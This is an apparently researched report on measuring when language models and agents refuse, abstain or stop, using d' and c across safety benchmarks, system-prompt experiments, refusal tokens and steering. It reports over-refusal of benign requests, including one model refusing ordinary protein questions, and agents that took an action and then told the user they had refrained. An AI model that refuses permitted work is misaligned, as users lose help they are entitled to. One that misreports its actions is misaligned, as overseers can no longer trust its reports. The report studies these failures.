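If a model declines a factual question, making it answer anyway can show whether declining prevented an error. This test doesn't work when a model refuses to help poison someone, because making it comply would reveal only what it can write, and an accurate reply would be the worst outcome. Whether the model should have helped depends on a policy about which requests deserve help, and people disagree about what that policy should be.

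Pan and colleagues warn that the Refusal Index (RI) may not extend to safety refusals. Unlike d', RI changes with the share of cases the model should decline, and the designers of a safety test choose that share. A developer could still calculate RI by counting requests the model should refuse under the policy, instead of questions it would get wrong if forced to answer. For d' and c, a hit in a safety test is refusing one of those requests, and a false alarm is refusing a request the model should answer under the policy.

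The share of harmful requests still matters when choosing a threshold. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 97% of its refusals are correct. But if only one request in 1,000 is harmful once the model is deployed, 97% of its refusals are mistakes.

### Moving the threshold or changing the policy

A system prompt can legitimately change what a model should refuse. A hospital pharmacist may need to know which dose of a drug is fatal, and a homework service for children may want to turn away questions about gambling that a general assistant should answer. A test should therefore change which refusals it counts as correct when the prompt describes such a setting, but not when the prompt contains only "put safety first", which is an instruction to refuse on less suspicion.

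Confusing the two can make a model that follows its prompt look faulty. Suppose a developer tests a prompt for the homework service on 200 requests, of which 100 are harmful in any setting, 60 are harmless in any setting, and 40 concern adult subjects that only the children's service should decline.

| Prompt | Refused, harmful anywhere | Refused, harmless anywhere | Refused, adult subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
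| Ordinary | 90 of 100 | 3 of 60 | 2 of 40 |
| Children's service | 90 of 100 | 3 of 60 | 34 of 40 |

Scored under the general assistant's policy, the new prompt raises false refusals from 5% to 37% and lowers d' from 2.93 to 1.61. When the same replies are scored under the children's policy, false refusals stay at 5%, correct refusals rise from 66% to 89%, and d' rises from 2.05 to 2.85.

The two effects can be separated by looking first at the requests that both policies treat alike. The model refuses the same number of these as before, so its threshold has not moved. If the prompt had only made the model more cautious, it would also have refused more of the 60 harmless requests.

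*OffTopicEval* (2025) tests a policy that exists only in the system prompt. The prompt gives the model a specific job, and the model should refuse requests outside that job, even harmless ones. The experimenters divided the prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. Qwen-3 30B refused 29.76% of plainly off-topic requests with the first paragraph and 82.29% with all eight, while accuracy on requests within the job changed little across the models. If Qwen's refusals of requests within the job stayed constant, its d' rose by about 1.5, roughly five times the largest gain from adding principles in the factual tests by Zong and colleagues. The fuller prompt probably helped because it gave the model more information about its job.

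A description of the setting can also reduce refusals. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that a short context prompt halved the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B refused legitimate requests. A prompt stating that the user was authorized mostly removed disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Writing the prompt in the language of the request reduced refusals further.

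But these results cover only one kind of error. The same prompt might also have made the model more willing to help with requests that a court has no reason to make. The experimenters chose half of their 500 test requests because Llama had refused them or added a disclaimer. Some of those refusals would not happen again even without the prompt, so choosing requests this way can exaggerate an improvement unless they measure the baseline again.

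### Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes

A safety test needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses anything related to poison will do well on a test made up of murder plots and cake recipes, but badly on one that also asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first dedicated test of this kind. It has 250 safe requests of ten types, many of which share words or phrasing with dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful, with 600 toxic ones as a check.

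*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, a 2026 essay from the organization TAIRC, summarizes OR-Bench's main result. Across 25 models, those that refused more toxic requests also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. However, OR-Bench's creators used software to generate and filter the requests, and they acknowledge that some harmful ones may be in the harmless set. Refusing those would be correct, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

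*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a more tightly matched test, with 47 sets of three requests about computational protein design. (Another 2026 benchmark, about answering from documents, has the same name.) Within each set, the task stays the same and the target changes. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The benchmark also has a separate set of 15 explicit requests for help with causing harm, all of which any well-designed model should refuse.

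The online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* lists nine models that refused at least 95% of the openly harmful requests. They refused between 3% and 91% of the benign ones. The table shows six of the nine. The last two columns show d' values calculated from the published rates, with the standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | d', benign against openly harmful | d', benign against dual-use |
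|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 100% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 96% | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 100% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 100% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 100% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Gemini ranks second of the six models in one d' column and fifth in the other. It answered most of the dual-use requests, which have a legitimate research purpose but concern dangerous organisms. Readers will consider it either excellent or nearly useless as a safeguard, depending on whether they think a model should help with such research. Weidener and colleagues count dual-use refusals as correct when they score discrimination, but they also say that only experts could judge whether refusals in the borderline tier were warranted. The leaderboard scores models on the openly harmful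 requests, so its rankings don't depend on this dispute.

The openly harmful requests are so easy to recognize that five of the six models refused them all, which makes d' hard to interpret. Opus 4.7 might be poor at telling benign requests from harmful ones, or it might tell them apart well but have such a low threshold for refusing that it refuses most benign requests too. A hit rate of 100% fits both explanations equally well. To distinguish them, we would need harmful requests that the model sometimes answers, or a prompt that raises its threshold.

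The 100% figures are also less certain than they look, because the 75 replies cover only 15 different requests. A model that would fail to refuse 15% of similar requests would still have about a 9% chance of refusing all 15.

### Experiments that change only the system prompt

In early tests, safety-oriented system prompts could increase both warranted and unwarranted refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth note this effect in XSTest, and TAIRC's essay reports it for OR-Bench, where its size varied between models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that safety prompts also raised refusals of harmless requests in most of the audio models it tested, while prompts that stressed helpfulness tended to lower them.

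When both rates rise, the threshold has moved, but discrimination may have changed too. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured both changes. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. Each family had vague prompts ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit prompts that defined when the priority applied, and explicit prompts that also gave instructions for doubtful cases. They gave each of ten open models 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt.

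Across the study's 13 models, c averaged 0.55 under the prompts that favored answering and 0.30 under those that favored refusing, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in every model. For a model with the average d' of about 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. d' differed by only about 0.2 between the best and worst families, but by 2 between the best and worst open models.

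More detailed prompts also made the models more willing to refuse. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with explicit ones that covered doubtful cases. The corresponding d' values were 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, so clearer instructions did not, on average, improve the choice of refusals.

The prompts' wording may explain this. Most of the vague prompts never mention refusing, while the longer ones usually do, even in the family that favors answering ("if it is clearly harmful, refuse"). Mentioning a way to abstain had a large effect on factual questions, and mentioning refusal may have a large effect here too. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of clarity.

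Several features of the test limit what it says about discrimination:

- All the harmless requests came from XSTest, but 400 of the 600 harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection with no harmless counterparts. Part of d' therefore reflects how easily a model can tell two datasets apart.
- Only a plain refusal counted as refusing. A model that answered a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative scored a miss. This may explain some of the lower d' under the prompts that favored clarification.
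- A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies. On 105 replies from the three commercial models, one human rater agreed with the final labels only 69% of the time, and most disagreements involved safe alternatives.
- The commercial models, GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each. The 28 that all models shared included just eight harmful ones.

The finding about thresholds is therefore solid for the open models and suggestive for the commercial ones. The finding about discrimination is an average. The differences between prompt families varied in direction from model to model, so a prompt could improve one model's judgment and harm another's without changing the average.

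Weidener and colleagues tried several system prompts on 36 of their biology requests, with five replies to each. Their ordinary prompt describes a helpful research assistant, and another describes the user as a credentialed researcher. A restrictive prompt instructs the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and ends with "When in doubt, refuse." The table gives the refusal rate across all three risk levels.

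| Model | Ordinary prompt | No system prompt | User vouched for | Restrictive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 31.1% |

Nova Pro went from refusing almost nothing to refusing 156 of 180 times. Only 120 of the 180 replies were to borderline or dual-use requests, so it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 times it received a benign request. The prompt asked for a stricter policy on dangerous biology, but the model also refused most questions about ordinary human proteins. Mistral's and DeepSeek's refusals could all have been to the riskier requests, so the same calculation can't show whether they refused benign ones.

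The two Claude models barely responded to the restrictive prompt, and most of their refusals came back as content-filter messages. Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter outside the model was producing these refusals. If so, a developer can do little to change them through the system prompt. When the prompt vouched for the user, Sonnet's refusals of benign requests rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, although Weidener and colleagues describe the Claude models as stable under all the prompts. With only 12 benign requests, the rise could be chance, but a developer who adds such a line to reduce refusals should check that it does not increase them.

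### When an agent should stop

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, so a bad decision can cancel a flight or delete a file. The request may be innocent, and the reason to stop is often an ambiguous instruction, a failed tool or a warning the agent finds partway through.

*AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair contains a sound task and a version with one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory requirements, conflicting records or an unusually large and irreversible action. As with harmful requests, people judge what counts as correct. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

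An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and stops on the other, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

GPT-5.5 had a higher d' and a higher c than GPT-5.4. It distinguished flawed tasks from sound ones about as well as Opus 4.7 did (d' of 1.78 for GPT-5.5 and 1.73 for Opus), but Opus stopped much more readily (c of 0.01, against 0.47 for GPT-5.5). Opus stopped on about 80% of the flawed tasks and 19% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.5 stopped on about 66% and 9%.

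These figures are based on what the agent told the user, not what it did. In 115 runs on flawed tasks (2.6%), the agent took the action and then said it had refrained, which counts as a correct stop in d'. In another 17.8%, the agent took no harmful action but didn't warn the user, which counts as a failure to stop. A developer should record the action and the message separately, because an agent that says it did not send a payment when it did is worse than one that stops without telling the user.

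The experimenters then added one of two clauses to the system prompts of three models and repeated the whole test. The mild clause said that if something was unclear or impossible, "you may ask the user a clarifying question or decline instead of proceeding." The strong clause listed problems to check for before acting, including ambiguity, contradictions, missing tools and conflicting results, and said that the agent must not proceed if any check failed. The rates of correct stops in the table are derived from the published d' and c.

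| Model | Added clause | Correct stops | Needless stops | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 46% | 5% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| | Mild | 67% | 10% | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| | Strong | 76% | 12% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 46% | 8% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| | Mild | 62% | 15% | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| | Strong | 69% | 10% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 80% | 19% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
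| | Mild | 89% | 29% | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| | Strong | 94% | 41% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

DeepSeek's results come closest to separating a threshold change from a policy change. With the mild clause, which gave permission to stop, the model stopped more often on both kinds of task, and d' barely changed. With the strong clause, which specified the problems that should make the model stop, c was about the same as with the mild clause, but d' rose by 0.45, with more correct stops and fewer needless ones. Specifying those problems seems to have helped the model choose when to stop.

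The experimenters wrote the strong clause knowing the benchmark's categories, so the clause's list matches the flaws in the test unusually well. A developer who knows less about what will go wrong can expect a smaller gain. The published intervals for d' are also wide, about ±0.25. DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores with the strong clause lie outside their original intervals, but the paper gives no interval for the change. The prompted runs for Gemini and Opus also accessed the models through a different service.

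Opus already stopped often, and both clauses mainly lowered its threshold for stopping further. With the strong clause, its score on complete pairs fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Whether that makes the setting worse depends on how harmful an unwarranted action is. If flawed tasks were as common as sound ones, the strong clause would be worthwhile once an unwarranted action was about 1.6 times as bad as a needless stop. If only one task in 20 were flawed, an unwarranted action would have to be about 31 times as bad, which might be true of bank transfers but probably not of calendar entries.

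A general instruction to be careful may not focus an agent's caution on the actions that matter most. Without the added clauses, the models refused about as often when a task called only for a report (62%) as when it would change something (63%). In 74% of the cases where they failed to stop at a problem that emerged during the work, the evidence had already appeared in a tool's output. It therefore makes sense to list the irreversible actions in the prompt, along with what the agent must confirm before each one.

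### A procedure for each deployment

The developer should write down what the model ought to do before looking at any replies. TAIRC's essay recommends this because the right response depends on the service, its users and the consequences of a mistake. It also recommends more categories than "answer" and "refuse", since the best reply to some requests is a partial answer, a question or a referral to a person. A few lines of such a policy might look like this:

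| Request | General assistant | Hospital pharmacy tool | Children's homework service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | Answer | Answer | Answer, and say to ask an adult |
| What dose of this heart drug is fatal? | Give safety information only | Answer | Refer to an adult |
| How do I calculate the odds in roulette? | Answer | Decline as off topic | Decline |
| How can I poison someone without being caught? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

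The test then has six steps:

1. Ask at least two people to label the requests independently under the written policy. Where they still disagree after discussion, keep those requests out of the main score and report them separately.
2. Write matched pairs, each with a request to refuse and a similar one to answer. Some pairs should be hard enough that the model makes mistakes, because rates of 0% and 100% can't separate the threshold from discrimination. For an agent, change one fact in the task or its environment.
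3. Mark the requests that every version of the policy treats alike. If a new prompt changes the refusals of these, it has moved the threshold or altered discrimination, whatever else it has done.
4. Run the current prompt and each candidate on all the requests, through the complete product. An outside filter may be making some of the refusals, and a test of the model alone would miss it.
5. Grade the whole reply, not just its opening. A model can apologize and then give dangerous instructions, or avoid any refusal and say nothing useful. For an agent, check the log of its actions too.
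6. For every prompt, report the share of requests it wrongly refused and the share it wrongly fulfilled, with the counts behind them, and then d' and c. List the most serious failures individually, because an average can hide them.

The number of harmful requests in the test limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If a model refuses all of 300 independently written requests, its true failure rate on similar ones could still be about 1%. For measuring false refusals, it helps to add a sample of ordinary requests from the product's own users to the matched pairs. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so their false-refusal rate will usually be higher than the rate users experience.

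## Setting the threshold by other means than wording

Even careful wording sometimes fails. A prompt may change how often the model abstains by more than the developer wants, as Moon's "I abstain" line did when it raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The model may decline equally often whatever threshold the prompt states. Or it may decline the wrong questions, as it did under Prompt C in the earlier example. A developer can deal with the first two problems by setting the cutoff in another way. Changing the cutoff won't fix the third, because declining the wrong questions is a failure of discrimination.

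The alternatives need different kinds of access and have different costs.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold outside the model | Probabilities of reply tokens | A few hundred labeled questions | One or two short queries |
| Training the model to decline | Fine-tuning | Thousands of training examples | None |
| Refusal token | Fine-tuning and token probabilities | Thousands of training examples | None |
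| Bias on an answer word | Ability to adjust token probabilities | About 50 labeled examples | None |
| Steering | Internal activations | Questions to find a direction, and about 50 labeled examples | Very little |
| Distillation (training a model to copy its steered self) | Weights | A steered copy and about 1,000 questions | None |

### A threshold outside the model

The developer can have the model answer every question and use separate software to select which answers to show. The software needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Moon used *P(True)*, the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct. In a fresh chat, the model is given the question and its proposed answer, and must reply with one letter for "True" or another for "False". P(True) is the probability of the "True" letter divided by the two letters' combined probability. Because a model may favor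 one letter, Moon asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

Raw P(True) is a poor guide to accuracy. When Moon showed only answers with a raw P(True) above 0.75, the average score with a penalty of 3 was −0.40, worse than the 0 for declining everything. The developer therefore has to recalibrate P(True) on labeled questions. If answers with a P(True) near 0.95 turn out to be right 70% of the time, the software treats 0.95 as 70% and withholds those answers at a threshold of 75%. Moon fitted this conversion with *isotonic regression*, which allows any shape as long as a higher P(True) never gets a lower estimate.

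Coverage therefore cannot rise as the threshold rises, which none of Moon's prompts guaranteed. The conversion puts the cutoff in a better place, but it can't improve discrimination because it never reverses the order of two answers.

The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, with results averaged over the 12 small checkpoints. Each score uses the penalty that matches its threshold.

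| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

A method that showed every right answer and no wrong ones would score about 0.47 at each threshold. The external threshold clearly beat the line only at 0.5, where it did so in all 12 checkpoints, mostly because it answered far more questions. When both methods answered the same number, neither was clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. At 0.75 the difference was within the margin of error, and at 0.9 grading about three replies per checkpoint differently would have erased it.

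The labels in this comparison came from the same set of questions as the test, though Moon never used a question's own label to judge it. A developer's labeled questions may resemble users' questions less closely. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it let through 29% of answers and scored about −0.26, well below the score for declining everything. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA at the same threshold, it was too cautious, letting through answers to only 11% of questions, but it still scored above zero.

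In both cases the cutoff was in the wrong place because of the labels used to set it. Using the wrong labels to choose a prompt can fail in the same way. At a threshold of 0.5, the prompts that scored best on TriviaQA did worse on PopQA than the badly calibrated external threshold.

The number of labeled questions also affects the score. On the final OLMo 3 release, at a threshold of 0.75, the method scored −0.04 with 100 labeled questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with all 2,540. Two hundred is therefore a reasonable minimum for a first attempt. A very strict threshold needs more, because few answers are likely enough to be right to meet it. At a threshold of 0.9, the method scored slightly below zero even with all 2,540.

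P(True) is the wrong signal for safety refusals because an accurate answer about how to poison someone would get a high P(True), and the software would show the answer.

### Training the decision

A developer who can fine-tune the model could try to teach it to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Moon tried this with the final OLMo 3 release, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions from outside the test set. Each question appeared with no rule, with an instruction never to abstain, and with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. When the prompt stated a threshold, the training target was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded that threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. In a later run, Moon used four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). The table compares the coverage on 1,000 test questions with that of the original model under an external threshold.

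| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

When trained on two thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is the more lenient threshold. At 0.75, which it had not seen in training, it scored no better than it would have by declining every question. At 0.9, the target response was an answer for only 3.3% of the training questions, so the model may have learned little more than to decline nearly everything at high thresholds.

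Training with four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and the model contradicted itself across thresholds on only 0.1% of questions, down from 14.6%. It also scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, neither of which appeared in training. The model still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, because its decisions at an unseen threshold matched an external threshold at that value no better than one at a neighboring trained value. But the test checks whether the model learned the exact training rule, and a model could fail it and still be useful. The comparison also rests on a single training run, which used 50% more examples.

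Adding one sentence to the prompt undid the training, which is a more worrying result for a product. When "Keep your reply to a few words" came before the question, coverage at 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94% in the two-threshold version and from 6% to 93% in the four-threshold one. The same sentence had raised the original model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so the training did not remove this weakness. A developer who fine-tunes a model to decline should test it with every formatting instruction the product uses.

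Moon also checked whether the model had learned to recognize what it knew or only which questions are hard. The two-threshold version chose which questions to answer no better than a policy based on how often other models answered them correctly, and training on another model's labels worked about as well as training on its own. So it had mostly learned a general sense of difficulty. A single run on Qwen2.5-7B was more encouraging, since training on that model's own labels worked better than training on OLMo's, and its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.05 to 0.09.

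Training a model for one fixed setting may be easier than training it to follow whatever number it is given. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each error penalty, up to 20 points. Moon notes that these models did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. A developer who uses this method needs a separate model for each setting they want to offer.

Training can raise a model's score without improving its choice of which questions to refuse. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain, with external confidence filters applied to the same starting model. They tested three models on three sets of factual questions, with each method answering the same share of questions. TruthRL chose its refusals better than a filter based on ordinary confidence. Against stronger filters, its remaining advantage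 came mainly from better answers. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by training the model to answer well and using a filter to decide when it should abstain.

### Refusal tokens

An earlier approach trains the model once and leaves the threshold adjustable. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on replies that began with one marker for refusals and another for answers. Before the model starts its reply to a request, the developer can read the probability of the refusal marker and insert the marker if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The rest of the reply usually matches the marker.

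The training data included about 10,000 refusals of five kinds of requests, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones, and about 1,000 ordinary answers to harmless requests that resembled them. Adding the markers to this data reduced refusals of the harmless lookalikes from 18% to 13%, while warranted refusals rose slightly in all five categories. The markers therefore seem to have made the model better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, even before anyone adjusted the threshold. Jain and colleagues suspect the size of this benefit depends on the model and training settings.

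Lowering the threshold to 0.1 then raised the average refusal rate from about 91% to 94% on requests that warranted refusal and from 13% to 23% on lookalikes. These rates imply a d' of about 2.4 before and 2.3 after, so the adjustment made the model more likely to refuse but had little effect on how well it distinguished the two kinds of request.

With a separate marker for each category, the developer can adjust one kind of refusal without the others. Lowering the threshold for two categories raised refusals in them by 5 and 8 points, while refusals of lookalikes rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. However, the model sometimes refuses even after producing the answer marker, as it did for 46 of 323 such requests in one count. Jain and colleagues list advantages of their method over system prompts, such as an explicit probability of refusal, but did not test the two against each other.

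Other papers changed what the marker covers and where it goes. *I Don't Know* (2024), published the same month, proposed a token for factual uncertainty. Its training moves probability to the token wherever the model would otherwise predict a wrong word, so it needs no labels for uncertainty. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) found that such a token works better after the answer than before it. A token at the start commits the model to expressing doubt before it has produced the answer.

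Moon's results fit this finding. The fine-tuned OLMo 3, which had to decide before answering, did nearly as well as a threshold on the model's earlier estimate of whether it knew the answer. It fell further short of a threshold on P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its finished answer is correct.

### Changing the activations

Refusal tokens can also help find the activation patterns used for steering. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes work by Alagharu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with category tokens and obtained separate directions for controlling different kinds of refusal. Steering is less selective in a model trained without such tokens. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between warranted and unwarranted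 refusals.

Dong and colleagues studied whether steering can move the cutoff without harming discrimination. Their test, FlipAct, asks whether using a tool makes sense in a physical situation. It gives each situation a number v for how far it is from normal and in which direction, with 0 as the goal. Each tool has a direction δ (+1 or −1) and a strength μ from 1 to 3. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal:

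ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is to use the tool when ΔU is above zero. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings a very dry room (v = −2) to 0, so ΔU is 2 and the answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), the same humidifier makes things worse, so ΔU is −2 and the answer is no. Language models estimated the tools' properties, but all 1,880 answers come from this rule. The same tool appears in opposite situations, so a model can't do well just by knowing what a humidifier is for.

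Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

probability of "Yes" = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity, as d' does, and τ, the point where the curve crosses 50%, corresponds to c. Here a high τ or c means reluctance to act, the reverse of c's meaning in the tables on factual questions.

The test covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. The cutoff depended less on size. For example, two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had τ values of 2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose cutoff the test could determine with reasoning turned off, 18 were too reluctant to act.

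Some of that reluctance was only a bias toward answering "No". When the question was reversed to "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant going ahead, four of 16 models switched from too reluctant to too willing. A developer whose test uses yes-or-no questions should therefore include some reversed ones. A model's cutoff on FlipAct also did not consistently predict its cutoff on other benchmarks, so developers need to measure it on the product's own task.

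Dong and colleagues steered each model along a direction in its activations that distinguished its own "Yes" answers from its "No" answers. In the main test, on a benchmark of when to call a software tool, all five models moved toward acting. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy fell by 3 points. Across 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward acting, but only four also passed all the controls, such as comparison with random directions. Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so d' stayed stable partly because of how they chose the strength.

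Distillation gave stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues trained four models, each to reproduce the answers its own steered copy gave on half of the FlipAct questions, and then tested them on the other half without steering. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

| Model | a: original / distilled / correct answers | τ: original / distilled / correct answers | Accuracy: original / distilled / correct answers |
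|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

Distillation moved the cutoff a long way but did not significantly change any model's sensitivity, a. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the test also ruled out a change in a of more than 0.12, but it was inconclusive for the other two models. On five outside benchmarks, AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The AUC result is more convincing evidence of stable sensitivity than the lack of a significant change in a.

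Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity in all four models and brought the cutoff close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the outside benchmarks, but the change in cutoff produced by distillation did.

Moving the cutoff helps only when it corrects a model that was too reluctant or too ready to act. On the outside benchmarks, distillation raised accuracy (averaged over cases that called for action and cases that did not) by up to 6 points where a model had been too reluctant. It lowered accuracy by about 10 points for Mistral-Small-24B on a benchmark where it was already too ready to act. Across five models and five benchmarks, steering toward action made 12 of the 25 results worse. When Dong and colleagues instead chose the direction and strength of steering from 50 labeled examples of each benchmark, only one result got worse.

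They also tried a much simpler method, adding a constant to the score of one answer word, such as "Yes". This made none of 20 results worse, and on 19 of them it did about as well as steering or better. There is therefore little reason to use steering when replies begin with a fixed answer word.

All these tests concern decisions to act. When Kumaran and colleagues used steering to add refusals on factual questions, those refusals were only slightly better chosen than random ones.

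### Choosing a method from the test result

The developer should start with the measured coverage and discrimination of the best prompt so far. If discrimination is sound but the model declines too often or too rarely, only the cutoff needs to move:

1. Try the remaining wordings and paraphrases, since they cost least.
2. If no wording gives the right coverage and the service provides token probabilities, collect at least 200 labeled questions like those users ask and set an external threshold on P(True). Recalibrate when the model or the mix of questions changes.
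3. If the model replies with a fixed word such as "Yes" or "No", adjust the score of that word, using about 50 labeled examples.
4. If the developer can train the model, use refusal tokens when different kinds of request need different thresholds. Distillation suits a single cutoff that has to hold without any extra machinery.

If discrimination is poor, a stricter cutoff reduces errors only by withholding many correct answers too. Suppose the language model would get half of the questions right if it answered them all, and the developer wants 75% of the answers shown to be right. Under the normal model with equal spread, the language model could answer about 37% of the questions with A's d' of 1.03, but only about three in every 100,000 with C's d' of 0.26.

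The next step is to check whether the model has a better signal of correctness than its refusals reflect. In the test by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its refusals did. In such a case, the developer can make the model answer every question, then withhold the answers that fall below an external threshold on the better signal. This helps because it changes which answers are withheld, not just how many.

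If no signal separates right answers from wrong ones, the developer has to create one or improve the model's answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a separate selector to judge answers. On TriviaQA, it answered more questions with fewer errors than a calibrated confidence filter, though the paper does not treat this as evidence of reliable abstention on other datasets. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a model's confidence scores on groups of questions, with a reward for answering as many as possible at a chosen level of risk. The training examples for either method should come from the product's own task, since models that became more sensitive on FlipAct did not become so on other tests. Until the new signal passes the same test, the product can send the affected questions to a person or a stronger model.
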